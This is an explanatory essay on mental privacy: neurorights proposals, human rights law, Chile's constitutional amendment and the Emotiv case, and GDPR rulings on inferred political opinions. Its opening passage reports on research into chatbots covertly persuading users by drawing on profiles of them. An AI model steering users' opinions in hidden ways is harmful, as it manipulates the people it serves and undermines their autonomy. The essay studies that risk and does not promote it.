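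The chatbot knew each user's opinion and, in many cases, had a summary of their preferences from their previous AI. This information didn't create opportunities to talk about basic income. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wanted to change many minds would have to argue openly, which is easier to notice and regulate.

Small effects can still matter when they reach enough people. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden effect would shift a hypothetical vote by about one percentage point. Among 20 million users, that would be 200,000 people. A margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 US presidential election. Rival campaigns can't answer an argument made in someone's private chat the way they can answer each other's advertisements. Chatbots may also become more influential as people rely on them for longer.

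This is a good reason to watch chatbot companies, but the estimate is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from a 1.6-point shift away from the intended position to a 3.7-point shift towards it. Basic income was also a favourable test, since few Americans have firm opinions on it, and persuading someone to switch parties is probably harder.

Scale is also a weak argument for worrying about profiling in particular, because it multiplies the effect of untailored messages too. On the figures from Hackenburg and colleagues, a law that prevented chatbots from tailoring their arguments would leave roughly 95% of their persuasive effect in place. Profiles built from years of chats might add more than the few facts used in those experiments, but there is still little evidence on long-term use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot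 for five days. Repeated use affected how close they felt to it and how competent they thought it was more than personalisation did, although personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice.

Profiling may be more useful for choosing whom to approach, and when, than for tailoring the message. The persuasion experiments can't measure this, because the researchers decided who took part. A campaign that can afford 100,000 conversations gains a lot from knowing which voters are undecided, even if it tells them all the same thing. Similarly, a payday lender that can find people in the week they run out of money doesn't need a better advertisement.

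## What is mental privacy, and does it need a right of its own?

Mental privacy is a person's control over who has access to her mental states and to information about them. A lender who works out from a customer's purchases that she is desperate for money takes away some of this control, and so does a manager who uses a headset to check whether an employee is bored. Few people deny that this control has value, but there is disagreement about whether existing human rights already protect it or the mind needs a right of its own.

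### The proposals

In the early 2000s, the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire began arguing for "cognitive liberty". Sententia defined it as the right to control one's own consciousness and "electrochemical thought process", according to *On Neurorights* (2021). Both were mainly worried about governments.

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, proposed four rights:

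- **Cognitive liberty** is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Other writers include a right to use such technology, but Ienca and Andorno set that aside.
- **Mental privacy** protects brain information from unauthorised collection, storage and use, including signals a person doesn't know she is producing.
- **Mental integrity** protects against unauthorised manipulation of neural activity that causes physical or psychological harm.
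- **Psychological continuity** protects a person's identity from changes she hasn't agreed to, even if they do her no harm. A hacker who altered a patient's brain stimulator so that he became more impulsive might violate this right even if the patient felt fine.

In the same year, Yuste and Goering (2017) wrote *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* on behalf of a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and engineers, some of them from Google and the neurotechnology company Kernel. The group wanted international treaties to protect identity and agency (the ability to choose one's own actions), and called such protections "neurorights". To protect privacy, it recommended that nobody share a person's neural data unless that person had explicitly opted in. It also wanted strict regulation of neural data sales, perhaps modelled on the laws against selling organs.

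These ideas became a list of five rights: identity, agency, mental privacy, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from algorithmic bias. In 2021, Yuste, Genser and Herrmann argued in *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* that existing treaties left gaps that only new human rights could close. The Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for the list, now says that the five rights are "not new human rights" and can be developed from existing treaties.

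Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, proposes a single right to cognitive liberty. In the Harvard Gazette's *We should be fighting for our cognitive liberty, says ethics expert* (2023), she defines it as "self-determination over our brains and mental experiences". Recognising it would mean updating the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. In Duke Law's podcast *The Battle for Your Brain*, she says self-determination would include seeing one's own brain data and changing one's own brain, as people already do when they drink a glass of wine.

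| Proposal | Against reading the mind | Against changing it | For using neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ienca and Andorno | Mental privacy, cognitive liberty | Cognitive liberty, mental integrity, psychological continuity | None |
| Neurorights Foundation | Mental privacy | Identity, agency | Fair access to augmentation |
| Farahany | Mental privacy, freedom of thought | Freedom of thought, self-determination | Self-determination |

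All three proposals include mental privacy, but they define it differently. Ienca and Andorno limit it to brain information recorded by a device, while the Neurorights Foundation refers to "data about their mental activity", which could include a chatbot's inference about its user. How far the law should extend beyond brain data is a separate dispute.

### The argument for a special right

The usual argument for protecting the mind separately has four steps:

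1. Thoughts are the last thing a person controls when others can watch everything else she does.
2. The brain produces signals involuntarily, so she can't easily withhold them.
3. She can't meaningfully consent to inferences that nobody can yet make.
4. If her mind isn't private, she can't think or choose freely.

People don't have much control over their thoughts (a song can get stuck in your head, for instance), but they have more control over which ones they disclose. Ienca and Andorno rely on the narrower claim about disclosure. They describe privacy as an ability as well as a right, because a competent adult can decide what to tell her doctor and what to tell her boss. A device that took information directly from her brain would bypass that decision.

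People have always inferred what others think and feel. Friends notice a forced smile, and police officers question suspects. In their 2017 paper, Ienca and Andorno accept that interrogation and polygraphs invaded mental privacy long before brain scanners existed, but reply that these methods are inaccurate and work only through proxies such as speech and pulse. Brain recordings are also proxies, and they are less accurate than the paper suggests. It cites a reliability of around 90% for fMRI lie detection, but simple countermeasures can sharply reduce that figure.

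A better argument is that software lets a company guess what millions of people think and feel without their noticing, and keep the results for years. A friend can guess the feelings of only the few people she knows, and they can usually see her watching. This difference is a good reason to reconsider the rules, but it applies at least as much to chats as to brain scans.

The evidence on whether people can withhold brain signals is mixed. Yuste and colleagues write that people produce most brain data unconsciously and outside their control. Volunteers in an fMRI scanner could disrupt the decoding of a story, but trained participants had less success against a P300 test. People with implants have the least protection, because they can't remove the electrodes.

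Bodily signals such as blushing and heart rate are involuntary too, so this step doesn't single out the brain. Farahany distinguishes brain data from purchases, typing and location, which are at least expressed behaviour. That is a real difference, but people often don't intend to express what others infer from their behaviour, such as when someone likes Hello Kitty on Facebook and others infer that she is a Democrat.

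The argument about consent is stronger. Suppose a woman lets a headset company store her brain recordings so its app can coach her in meditation. Five years later, the company develops a decoder that detects early signs of depression. She agreed to the storage, but she couldn't have considered a use that didn't exist. Yuste and Goering want consent forms to specify who will use the data, for what purposes and for how long, so that the company would have to ask her again.

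Specific consent still has limits. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) points out that users may not understand how software turns neural signals into guesses about emotion or attention. Consent also cannot protect people who never agree to share anything. Yuste and Goering concede that data from willing sharers, combined with search histories and other records, could support "good enough" conclusions about everyone else. If a company learns from 10,000 volunteers which shopping habits go with a particular brain response, it can apply the pattern to customers who have never worn a headset. These are good reasons to restrict what companies do with inferences, whatever an individual has agreed to, and they apply equally to DNA and chat histories.

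Farahany describes people using private thought to work out who they are, for example, or to consider whether to act on a crush or imagine resisting a tyrannical government. Someone who believed others could see these thoughts might try not to have them. The nearest evidence is a fall in visits to Wikipedia's terrorism-related articles in 2013, but that concerns reading. Nobody seems to have measured whether people also think less freely when they believe a machine is monitoring their brains. They plausibly do, even if the machine is inaccurate, so a right that covered only successful mind reading would leave out some of the harm.

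### Privacy and freedom of thought

Human rights law already protects privacy in general terms. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member countries, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. According to *Neurotechnology and Human Rights in Europe* (Blasi Casagran, 2025), the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted private life to include psychological integrity. Privacy is a qualified right, which means a government may limit it for a legitimate purpose, such as preventing crime, if the limit is necessary and proportionate.

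Freedom of thought gives stronger protection, but only to its inner side. Its outer side is the freedom to act on one's beliefs, for example by worshipping or joining a religious procession, and a government may restrict this to protect public safety. The inner side, which lawyers call the *forum internum*, is the freedom to hold and change one's thoughts. It is absolute, so not even national security can justify interfering with it. In 1993, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, added that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts or religion.

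Yuste and colleagues see gaps in both rights. They object that the committee's official comments on these articles don't mention technology and that its comment on privacy doesn't mention the privacy of thoughts. They are wrong about technology, because the 1988 comment on privacy requires states to regulate personal information held on computers and "other devices". In any case, failing to mention a particular device wouldn't leave a gap, since the right to privacy protects email even though the treaty's drafters never mentioned it.

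Bublitz (2022) argues in *Novel Neurorights* that human rights are abstract so that they can cover cases nobody foresaw. He also cites the 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis that helped establish privacy as a legal idea. They wrote that each person could normally decide how far to communicate "his thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" to others. On this reading, mental privacy is one of the oldest parts of the right to privacy.

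The principle is therefore well established, but Blasi Casagran notes that the European court has never decided a case about intercepted neural data. Nobody knows how it would treat an employer who required workers to wear EEG caps, or whether it would consider the case under the right to privacy, freedom of thought or both.

### Is inference alone a violation?

The choice between the two rights matters because a government can justify some invasions of privacy but can never justify interfering with the inner side of freedom of thought. If inferring a thought violates freedom of thought even when nobody punishes or coerces the thinker, then all such inference is forbidden.

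Shaheed (2021) supports a broad reading of the right in *Freedom of thought*, his report as the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. He suggests it may include freedom from having to disclose one's thoughts, from punishment for them and from impermissible attempts to alter them, along with a duty on governments to maintain conditions for free thought. Since he lists disclosure and punishment separately, a government could violate the right without punishing anyone. It would also be strange if the police couldn't force a woman to state her religion but could lawfully read it from her brain while she stayed silent.

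The objection to an absolute right is that people infer one another's thoughts all the time. A teacher notices that a pupil is bored, and a jury decides from a defendant's actions whether he intended to kill. If every such inference violated the right, no murder trial could be lawful. To keep the right absolute, courts have to define it narrowly and leave ordinary inference to the law of privacy.

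One possible boundary is compulsion. In *Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010), a case about identity cards with a box for religion, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can't oblige people to disclose their beliefs or to act in a way that reveals them. The ruling covers a compulsory brain test, but less clearly a secret one, because nobody makes the person do anything.

Another possible boundary is whether the person has expressed anything. A jury reasons from what a defendant did, whereas a brain test is meant to detect something he may never have acted on. This boundary would bring secret brain reading under freedom of thought and leave inference from posts and purchases to privacy law. Faces and heartbeats are hard to classify, since people display them to others without choosing to. Expression is still the better boundary, because a government shouldn't escape an absolute prohibition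 by acting in secret.

Even with a separate right to mental privacy, most of the protection would still have to come from privacy law. When the lie detector at the Serbian-Hungarian border classified a traveller's honest answers as lies, it didn't gain access to her thoughts. A right against access to thoughts would protect only people whose thoughts are inferred correctly. Privacy and data protection law can cover both correct and incorrect inferences, and punishing someone because of an incorrect one could also violate other rights.

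### Rights inflation and weak foundations

Bublitz's main objection to neurorights is that declaring too many human rights devalues all of them. Human rights are powerful because there are few of them and they protect the most basic interests. If every worthy cause becomes a human right, governments will find it easier to treat all human rights as aspirations rather than obligations. New rights also have drawbacks, since strict rules on neural data could obstruct medical research and strong mental privacy could keep evidence from a court.

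Bublitz tests the five neurorights against criteria that the legal scholar Philip Alston proposed in 1984. A new right should protect a fundamentally important value, add something to existing law, be able to win wide international agreement and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. The right to free will fails because philosophers have argued for centuries about what free will is, and judges would have to settle the question before applying the right. Equal access to augmentation fails partly because cultures reasonably disagree about enhancing the brain. He finds only mental privacy precise enough, but he considers it redundant.

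He also objects that the campaign had little legal scholarship behind it. Knowing what a scanner can do doesn't make neuroscientists experts in drafting constitutions. When he wrote, the campaign had published only brief descriptions of its five rights, although it was already advising lawmakers and Chile had acted on the idea.

Ienca and Andorno anticipate the charge of inflation and argue that their four proposed rights meet Alston's criteria. They compare neuroscience with genetics, where a 1997 UN declaration recognised a new right not to know one's genetic information. The comparison gives them limited support, because that right added something that privacy didn't obviously contain. They also argue that cognitive liberty can't be reduced to existing rights because every other freedom depends on it, but this doesn't follow, since freedom of thought might already protect what the other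 freedoms depend on.

Farahany replies, more practically, that companies now tend to collect data unless people opt out, whereas under a recognised right to cognitive liberty, an employer who wanted to monitor workers' brains would have to justify a narrow exception. Bublitz himself accepts that separating one right from a broader one can be useful if there are compelling legal or symbolic reasons. But a human rights treaty mainly binds governments, so workers would still need national laws that bind their employers. Stanford Law School similarly warns that rights language may remain aspirational without legislation and enforcement.

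The two sides are now closer on mental privacy than the word "neurorights" suggests. Bublitz wants to develop existing rights to deal with new technology, and the Neurorights Foundation says the rights it proposes can come from existing treaties.

### Interpreting the rights that exist

Many human rights lawyers would rather reinterpret existing rights than add new ones. If an employer secretly recorded workers' EEG, a court could hold that the recording interfered with their private life, then ask whether it served a legitimate purpose and went no further than necessary. Judges already know how to apply this test, and victims in countries with a human rights court could bring such a claim today.

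The best reply is that courts move slowly and depend on someone bringing a case. A woman whose headset secretly ranks her responses to pictures of banks won't sue, because she doesn't know it is happening. Even if she finds out, she normally has to go through her national courts before she can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, and by then the company may have sold her data. Blasi Casagran therefore wants Europe to recognise cognitive liberty and mental privacy explicitly.

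A new treaty would also be slow, because governments would have to negotiate and ratify it. Judges would still have to decide what "mental privacy" meant in each case. The UN Human Rights Committee could act faster by publishing a comment explaining how privacy and freedom of thought apply to neurotechnology. Yuste and colleagues propose such comments, among other measures, and Farahany wants the same committee to recognise cognitive liberty. In November 2025, UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation that places mental privacy within the human rights framework.

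An official interpretation, backed by detailed national laws, would provide most of what a new right could offer. The laws would need to specify who may collect recordings, how long they may keep them and how people can challenge an inference, because a sentence in a treaty can't settle those questions.

### Is a person a brain?

A more philosophical objection is that neurorights rest on a mistaken picture of what a person is. *Neurorights in the Constitution* (2024) reconstructs the reasoning that critics object to: brain activity produces our humanity, so technology that alters our mental capacities alters our humanity, and so protecting brain activity defends humanity. Critics call this neuroessentialism. Personality is closely related to the brain, but that doesn't make the two identical. A man's jealousy, for instance, also involves his marriage, his memories and what his neighbours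 have told him, and a complete description of his neurons might be a poor way to understand it.

If lawmakers think a person's real self is in the brain, they may protect an EEG recording that reveals almost nothing and overlook a diary or chat history that reveals a great deal. Bublitz suspects that "not much" distinguishes neural data from search histories, location records and bank data.

Defenders can reply that protecting the brain doesn't require any theory of the person. The law gives special protection to homes and letters because people keep private things in them, and this implies nothing about what a person is. The brain could deserve protection for the same reason. This reply answers the philosophical charge, but the case for brain-specific rights then depends on what brain recordings reveal, and for now words often reveal more. *Neurorights* (2026), an article on legal reform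 in Brazil, describes mental privacy as covering inference as well as access and collection, which fits the evidence better than a right limited to brain recordings.

### A compelled brain test

Suppose detectives investigating a murder want to force a suspect to take a P300 test of whether she recognises details of the crime. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe would forbid this even with a court order. Ienca and Andorno quote his proposal that the skull should be "a domain of absolute privacy", but they are less sure. They see a case for allowing a compulsory brain scan with a warrant when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, since a scan is painless and courts in many countries can order DNA tests.

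Ienca and Andorno find the case harder under the rule against self-incrimination than under privacy. The European court distinguishes evidence that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood, from evidence that doesn't, such as her answers to questions. Ienca and Andorno discuss a reading on which the rule protects her only if the police need her active cooperation. It would then protect her from a P300 test that required her to press buttons, but perhaps not from India's BEOS test, in which she only sits and listens. On this reading, she would lose protection if engineers made a test easier to force on her by removing the need for her active cooperation.

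In *Selvi*, India's Supreme Court avoided this problem by adopting the better rule, which treats what a suspect knows as testimony however investigators extract it. Ienca and Andorno leave the question open, but they worry that reliable mind reading would make the right to silence meaningless, because the police could learn a suspect's thoughts without the suspect speaking.

Today's tests would probably fail under a qualified right too, because a court could hardly call their use proportionate given how often they err. If detectives tested 200 people who had access to a building, one of whom was the murderer, the better method from the study by Kim and colleagues would flag about six innocent people and miss the murderer almost a quarter of the time.

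The choice between absolute and qualified protection would matter more if the tests became nearly perfect. A qualified right might then permit them in murder cases, and some killers who would otherwise go free would go to prison. But a government with a reliable test would be tempted to extend the exception from murder to terrorism and then to protest. The right to silence already lets some guilty people go free, and most democracies accept that. There is a strong case for an absolute rule when the state both compels the test and uses the result against the person.

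Applying the same rule to every estimate of a mental state would be too strict. Farahany defends fatigue monitoring for lorry drivers and miners if the device gives only a score from 1 to 5, the employer uses the score for safety, and nobody uses it for hiring or firing. She thinks a driver might reasonably prefer this to having a camera pointed at their face for the whole journey. Similar conditions could work for airline pilots, whose mistakes can kill hundreds of people.

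A qualified right would require the airline to show that the detector works on pilots it wasn't trained on, and the existing studies of drivers are too small to establish that. The right should also prevent the manufacturer from keeping the EEG recording, which may reveal more than the score does.

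## What did Chile's constitutional amendment change?

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment is only two sentences long and leaves the details to later laws, though journalists reported it as the adoption of neurorights.

### How five rights became two sentences

The amendment's main sponsor was Guido Girardi, a doctor and senator who chaired the Senate's committee on the future, science and technology. He began working on the idea with Rafael Yuste in 2019, according to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026). Yuste had spoken at the Congreso del Futuro, a science conference that the Senate organises.

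On 7 October 2020, Girardi and four senators from other parties proposed the amendment. Their explanatory statement, which appears in Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), listed the five rights from Yuste's campaign. The article they drafted named none of them, and its wording then changed repeatedly. Reche Tello (2021), in *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología*, compares the versions:

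| Date | Version | Protection for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Senators' proposal | Nobody may use technology to increase, reduce or disturb a person's integrity without consent |
| January 2021 | President's version | None mentioned |
| January 2021 | Girardi's version | Accessing, recording or altering neural activity requires both legal authority and consent |
| April 2021 | Senate | Legislation should "tend" to protect brain activity and information from it |
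| July 2021 | Chamber of Deputies | Science and technology must protect life and integrity, including brain activity and information from it |
| September 2021 | Final text | Legislation must especially protect brain activity and information from it |

Girardi's version came closest to a right to mental privacy. It would also have added "mental intimacy" and neural data to the constitution's existing privacy guarantee. The committee dropped it for a compromise with the government. Yuste supported the compromise because he considered it more precise. Lorena Donoso, a law professor, advised against adding the word "mental" because courts might then conclude that the paragraph was only about neurorights.

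The senators also had to decide where to put the new paragraph in Article 19, the constitution's list of basic rights. Number 1 covers life and physical and psychological integrity, and number 4 covers privacy. The lawyer Ciro Colombara told the committee that reading people's thoughts invades their privacy, but making them want something violates their integrity. He therefore favoured number 1, which the sponsors had chosen.

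Hardly anyone in Congress opposed the amendment. The Senate approved it in principle 37 to 0 in December 2020, and approved the compromise 39 to 0 the following April. In the Chamber of Deputies, 143 members supported it in principle and one abstained. The Senate committee then rejected the Chamber's wording, partly because "including brain activity" might prompt arguments about what else integrity included. A joint committee settled the final text, which the Chamber passed on 29 September 2021 with 121 votes in favour and five abstentions, according to Marca Chile's *Chile passes law to protect "neuro-rights" or brain rights* (2021).

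### What the amendment requires

The amendment, *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial, 2021), requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and psychological integrity. It also requires legislation to regulate the use of such developments on people and especially to protect "brain activity, as well as the information coming from it".

These words are the only mention of the brain, and they impose a duty on lawmakers. They don't define brain activity, require consent or forbid companies to record a person's EEG.

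Of the five proposed neurorights, only mental privacy has a clear counterpart in Chile's amendment, and its details depend on later legislation. The amendment doesn't mention identity, free will, fair access to augmentation or algorithmic bias, so the popular claim that Chile enacted a list of neurorights is wrong. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights* also overstates the amendment by describing it as "guaranteeing mental privacy".

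The paragraph's position under number 1 has a practical benefit. Anyone who believes someone has violated her rights under that number can bring a "protection action", a constitutional claim that goes straight to an appeals court. Girardi used this procedure against a headset company.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

In March 2022, Girardi received an Insight, an EEG headset he had bought from the website of Emotiv, a San Francisco company. He accepted the company's terms when he created an account and again when he linked the headset to that account. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, but he used the free licence and couldn't export them without paying for the professional version.

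Girardi complained that Emotiv didn't adequately protect its users' brain data. He listed risks such as hacking, resale and uses he hadn't agreed to. He also objected that the company kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after customers closed their accounts. He mainly asked the court to order Emotiv to change its privacy policy, stop selling the Insight in Chile until it did, and delete his recordings.

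Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented, that he could have withdrawn his consent at any time but had never asked to, and that the risks were hypothetical. The company also argued that the data protection law did not cover its research data because they were anonymous and therefore counted as statistics.

Chile's health authorities told the appeals court that the Insight needed no authorisation from them. The customs service said that the headset did need a customs certificate, and that it could find none. Girardi lost in the appeals court in May 2023, but the Corte Suprema de Chile (2023), the country's Supreme Court, reversed the decision on 9 August. Its reasoning had four main parts:

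1. The amendment was a "direct mandate of protection", and several international declarations also connected science with human rights.
2. Law 20.120, on scientific research involving humans, requires prior, express and informed consent. Making data anonymous didn't remove this requirement, and a customer who accepted a product's terms had not thereby agreed to research.
3. The headset recorded something that had once been entirely private and that only doctors used to handle. The authorities therefore had to examine it before anyone sold it in Chile.
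4. The headset had no customs certificate.

The court concluded that Emotiv had violated the rights to integrity and privacy. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings, and it ordered the public health institute and customs service to assess the headset and take whatever steps the law required. This was less than Girardi had asked for, as the court didn't suspend sales or require a new privacy policy. It also didn't find that anyone had hacked, sold or decoded his recordings.

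### How much depended on the amendment?

The court could have reached most of this result under older law. The research consent rule dates from 2006, and the constitution already protected privacy. The missing customs certificate was unrelated to neurorights. Belisario and colleagues argue that the court should have ordered deletion under the 1999 data protection law, which lets people have their data cancelled. The court made very little use of consumer law, mentioning customers only to explain why buying a device isn't the same as joining a study.

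The amendment mattered more to the demand for a health review. The health institute had said that the Insight needed no authorisation, and the court identified no statute that required one. *La deferencia judicial a las agencias expertas* (Bravo Alliende, 2024) treats the ruling as a question of how far judges should defer to expert agencies. The court didn't defer, and it used an instruction to lawmakers as a reason to impose duties on a company and its regulators. The amendment's first sentence partly supports this, because it requires technology to respect integrity without waiting for further legislation. But another court could easily disagree, since Chilean judgments formally bind only the parties to the case.

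The research statute was already in force, so Belisario and colleagues' further criticism that the court relied on "a future law" is unfair. But they are right that the court never decided whether brain recordings are personal data, or whether they belong to the more strictly protected category of sensitive data. Future customers therefore can't tell which rules protect them.

They also call the case a piece of theatre, because Girardi had sponsored the amendment and knowingly accepted Emotiv's terms. It was certainly a test case, but the same terms applied to customers who knew far less about neurotechnology than he did and were even less likely to understand what they were accepting.

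### The neuroprotection bill

A companion bill, which reached the Senate on the same day as the amendment, was supposed to set out the detailed rules. Its ten articles included a definition of neural data, a ban on interfering with neural connections, and a requirement that consent forms list the possible physical, cognitive and emotional effects of a technology.

Pedro Maldonado, a Chilean neuroscientist, told the Senate committee he feared the draft would leave a loophole for techniques that measure blood flow, such as fMRI, because it defined neural data as information obtained directly or indirectly from the activity patterns of neurons. He also said that researchers don't know enough about the nervous system to list every possible effect, so the consent rule could discourage research.

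Yuste answered that lawmakers could solve many of these problems by extending the existing medical rules to headsets and other devices that don't require surgery. Reche Tello doubts that medical procedures would suit products people buy for entertainment. Someone who buys a gaming headset will probably just click "accept", whereas a patient receiving an implant can discuss the risks with a surgeon.

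Doctors had more serious objections. Ruiz, Ramos-Vergara and colleagues, in *Efectos negativos en la investigación y el quehacer médico en Chile*, warn that a literal reading of the bill could interfere with both research and current treatments. Belisario and colleagues explain that the bill would prohibit brain-computer interfaces for patients who can't consent, even though a device might be their only way to communicate. Its broad definition of neurotechnology could also cover deep brain stimulation and monitoring under anaesthesia, and some patients, such as those who have just had a severe stroke, can't sign a consent form before treatment.

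These are good reasons to rewrite the bill to allow exceptions for emergencies and consent by relatives. Girardi's own proposal for the constitution would have let a representative consent on a person's behalf. These objections are much weaker against the amendment, which contains no such prohibition.

The constitution requires legislation to protect brain activity, but Congress has not passed the bill written for that purpose. Belisario and colleagues report that the bill is still pending and unlikely to be revived, and that the president hasn't renewed its priority status.

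### The new data protection law

In 2024, Congress passed Law 21.719 to replace Chile's general rules on personal data. The law, set to take effect on 1 December 2026, creates a data protection agency and protects sensitive data more strictly. Sensitive data include health data, biometric data and data that reveal a person's political affiliation or ideological convictions.

The law has no separate category for neural data, so how it protects an EEG recording depends on what the recording shows and how a company uses it. Signs of epilepsy would be health data. The law defines biometric data as physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that can identify a person uniquely, which would cover a recording used to recognise the wearer. A concentration score is harder to classify, because it may reveal neither an illness nor an identity.

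The law also gives inferences some protection. Its definition of profiling includes automated predictions about a person's health, interests and behaviour, and people can object to significant decisions based solely on such processing. A prediction that someone is a socialist plausibly counts as sensitive data, because it purports to reveal her convictions. The law is too new for courts to have settled whether such a prediction does count, or whether it matters if the prediction is wrong.

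### Was the amendment necessary?

The amendment gave Congress a duty to legislate on brain activity, which the constitution's older guarantees had not singled out for legislation. Belisario and colleagues consider the amendment redundant because the constitution already protected psychological integrity and privacy. That is a convincing argument against creating a new right, but the amendment created only a duty to legislate. Congress has not fulfilled that duty, which makes it less valuable.

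Some critics also find the wording too vague. The phrase "brain activity" could refer to anything from a raw EEG signal to a thought, and the amendment doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. Reche Tello sees an advantage in broad wording because it can cover future technologies. Such wording is reasonable for a constitution if ordinary laws supply the definitions, but judges in Chile still have to work without them.

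Belisario and colleagues suspect that there was little real debate behind the near-unanimous votes. The Senate record partly supports them. Senator Francisco Huenchumilla voted in favour but complained that the committee needed to hear from constitutional law professors. José Miguel Insulza shared his doubts but still changed his abstention to a yes. However, a constitutional law professor attended the committee's later sessions, and the two chambers then argued over the wording. Congress did examine the text, and in the process removed most of what the sponsors had originally wanted.

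### Other Latin American measures

Few places in the region have followed Chile in enacting such protections. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul added protection for neurorights to its constitution in December 2023. An amendment to Brazil's national constitution to protect mental integrity, introduced the same year, is only a proposal. Mexican legislators have also proposed constitutional changes, but these do not seem to have become law.

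An Argentine bill, *Ley de protección de la actividad cerebral, privacidad mental y neurodatos* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025), is more explicit than Chile's amendment. It names mental privacy, cognitive liberty and mental identity among the things it would protect by regulating technologies that record, interpret or alter neural signals. In Colombia, a bill on principles for neuroscience, neurotechnology and human rights was still awaiting its first Senate debate in August 2025, according to the *Informe de ponencia para primer debate en Senado* (Senado de Colombia, 2025). Neither document is evidence of a right that people can already enforce in court.

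### Moods and opinions inferred from posts

Courts would probably limit "information coming from" brain activity to information obtained by measuring the brain. Suppose a company analyses a Chilean woman's posts, without ever recording her brain, and concludes that she is depressed and leans to the left. She could argue that her posts come from brain activity because she couldn't have written them without a brain. But that reading would also cover a shopping list, and the phrase would no longer distinguish brain information from any other kind.

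The amendment's first sentence might help her more, because it covers all scientific and technological development. If the company used its conclusions to exploit her depression, she could claim that it had failed to respect her psychological integrity. That claim would be harder to make if the company only stored its conclusions.

The senators knew about this kind of inference. During the debates, Girardi mentioned Cambridge Analytica and complained that digital platforms collect data without people noticing. He treated regulating those platforms as a further task. The woman would therefore do better to rely on the constitution's privacy guarantee and the data protection law, which both apply whether or not anyone has measured her brain. The reasoning in the Emotiv case could also help her, because if a customer who accepts a headset's terms hasn't agreed to research, it isn't obvious that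 someone who publishes a post has agreed to a psychological profile.

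## How does European law treat what is inferred about a person?

The Chilean woman whose posts made her look depressed and left-wing would have a clearer case in the European Union. Courts there have ruled on political leanings that Austria's postal service assigned to people without asking them. They applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed most handling of personal data in the EU since 2018.

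### Austrian Post's party scores

Austrian Post sells addresses to advertisers as well as delivering letters. From 2017, it also estimated how interested people were in advertising from each of five political parties. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2021), describes the method in its judgment *Ro 2021/04/0007*:

1. Polling firms asked anonymous respondents about their interest in election advertising, along with their age, education, income and place of residence.
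2. Post divided the population into marketing groups based on such facts.
3. It used the polls and regional election results to calculate how likely the members of each group were to want advertising from each party.
4. It put named individuals into these groups and gave them their group's scores, from "very low" to "very high".

A woman's score therefore depended on people who resembled her, not on anything she had said or done. If 30% of her group wanted advertising from the Greens, compared with 12% of all Austrians, a "high" score would be useful to an advertiser but wrong about 70% of the group.

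Press reports led Austria's data protection authority to investigate in January 2019. By then Post had party scores for about 2.2 million people, according to datenrecht.ch. The authority ordered Post to stop, and in October it fined Post 18 million euros, according to the EDPB's *Administrative criminal proceedings of the Austrian data protection authority against Österreichische Post* (2019). The fine also covered Post's use of parcel deliveries and changes of address for marketing. A court cancelled the fine in 2020 but later upheld a reduced fine of 16 million euros, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Austrian Post*.

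### Is an inference personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *W214 2226350-1*, the federal administrative court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2021) considered Post's argument that an average describes a group and not any of its members.

Two rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, point in different directions. In *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal memos in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about an applicant were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access lets people check whether their data are correct, and that an applicant can't check a legal analysis in that way.

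The Court took a broader view of personal data in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. Opinions and assessments count if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect.

Post relied on *YS*, but the Austrian courts followed *Nowak*. The lower court found that the scores met all three tests: they made a statement about a named person, they were meant to avoid wasting advertising on the wrong people, and they affected which advertising she received. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed, and held that it made no difference whether a score was true. It distinguished a legal analysis from a calculated result that a company attaches to a particular person.

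This must be right, because people would otherwise lose their rights over the statements they most need to correct. *YS* may still matter for the reasoning behind a score, because a company could argue that the weight its model gives to age or postcode is analysis rather than information about a person.

### Political opinions and health, revealed indirectly

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. To process any of these data, a company needs an exception, such as the person's explicit consent. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2025), has held that the company must also meet the GDPR's ordinary conditions.

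Post had no consent, so the case depended on whether likely interest in a party's advertising reveals a political opinion. The lower court thought it did, because each person's scores for several parties together suggested which party she favoured and which she rejected. Someone could discriminate against her for an opinion she was only suspected of holding, which Article 9 exists to prevent. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof dismissed Post's appeal in December 2021. The Supreme Court had already reached the same conclusion in a separate case, reasoning that the score attributed a political opinion to the plaintiff, according to CMS.

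The Court of Justice has since given Article 9 a similarly broad reading in three cases:

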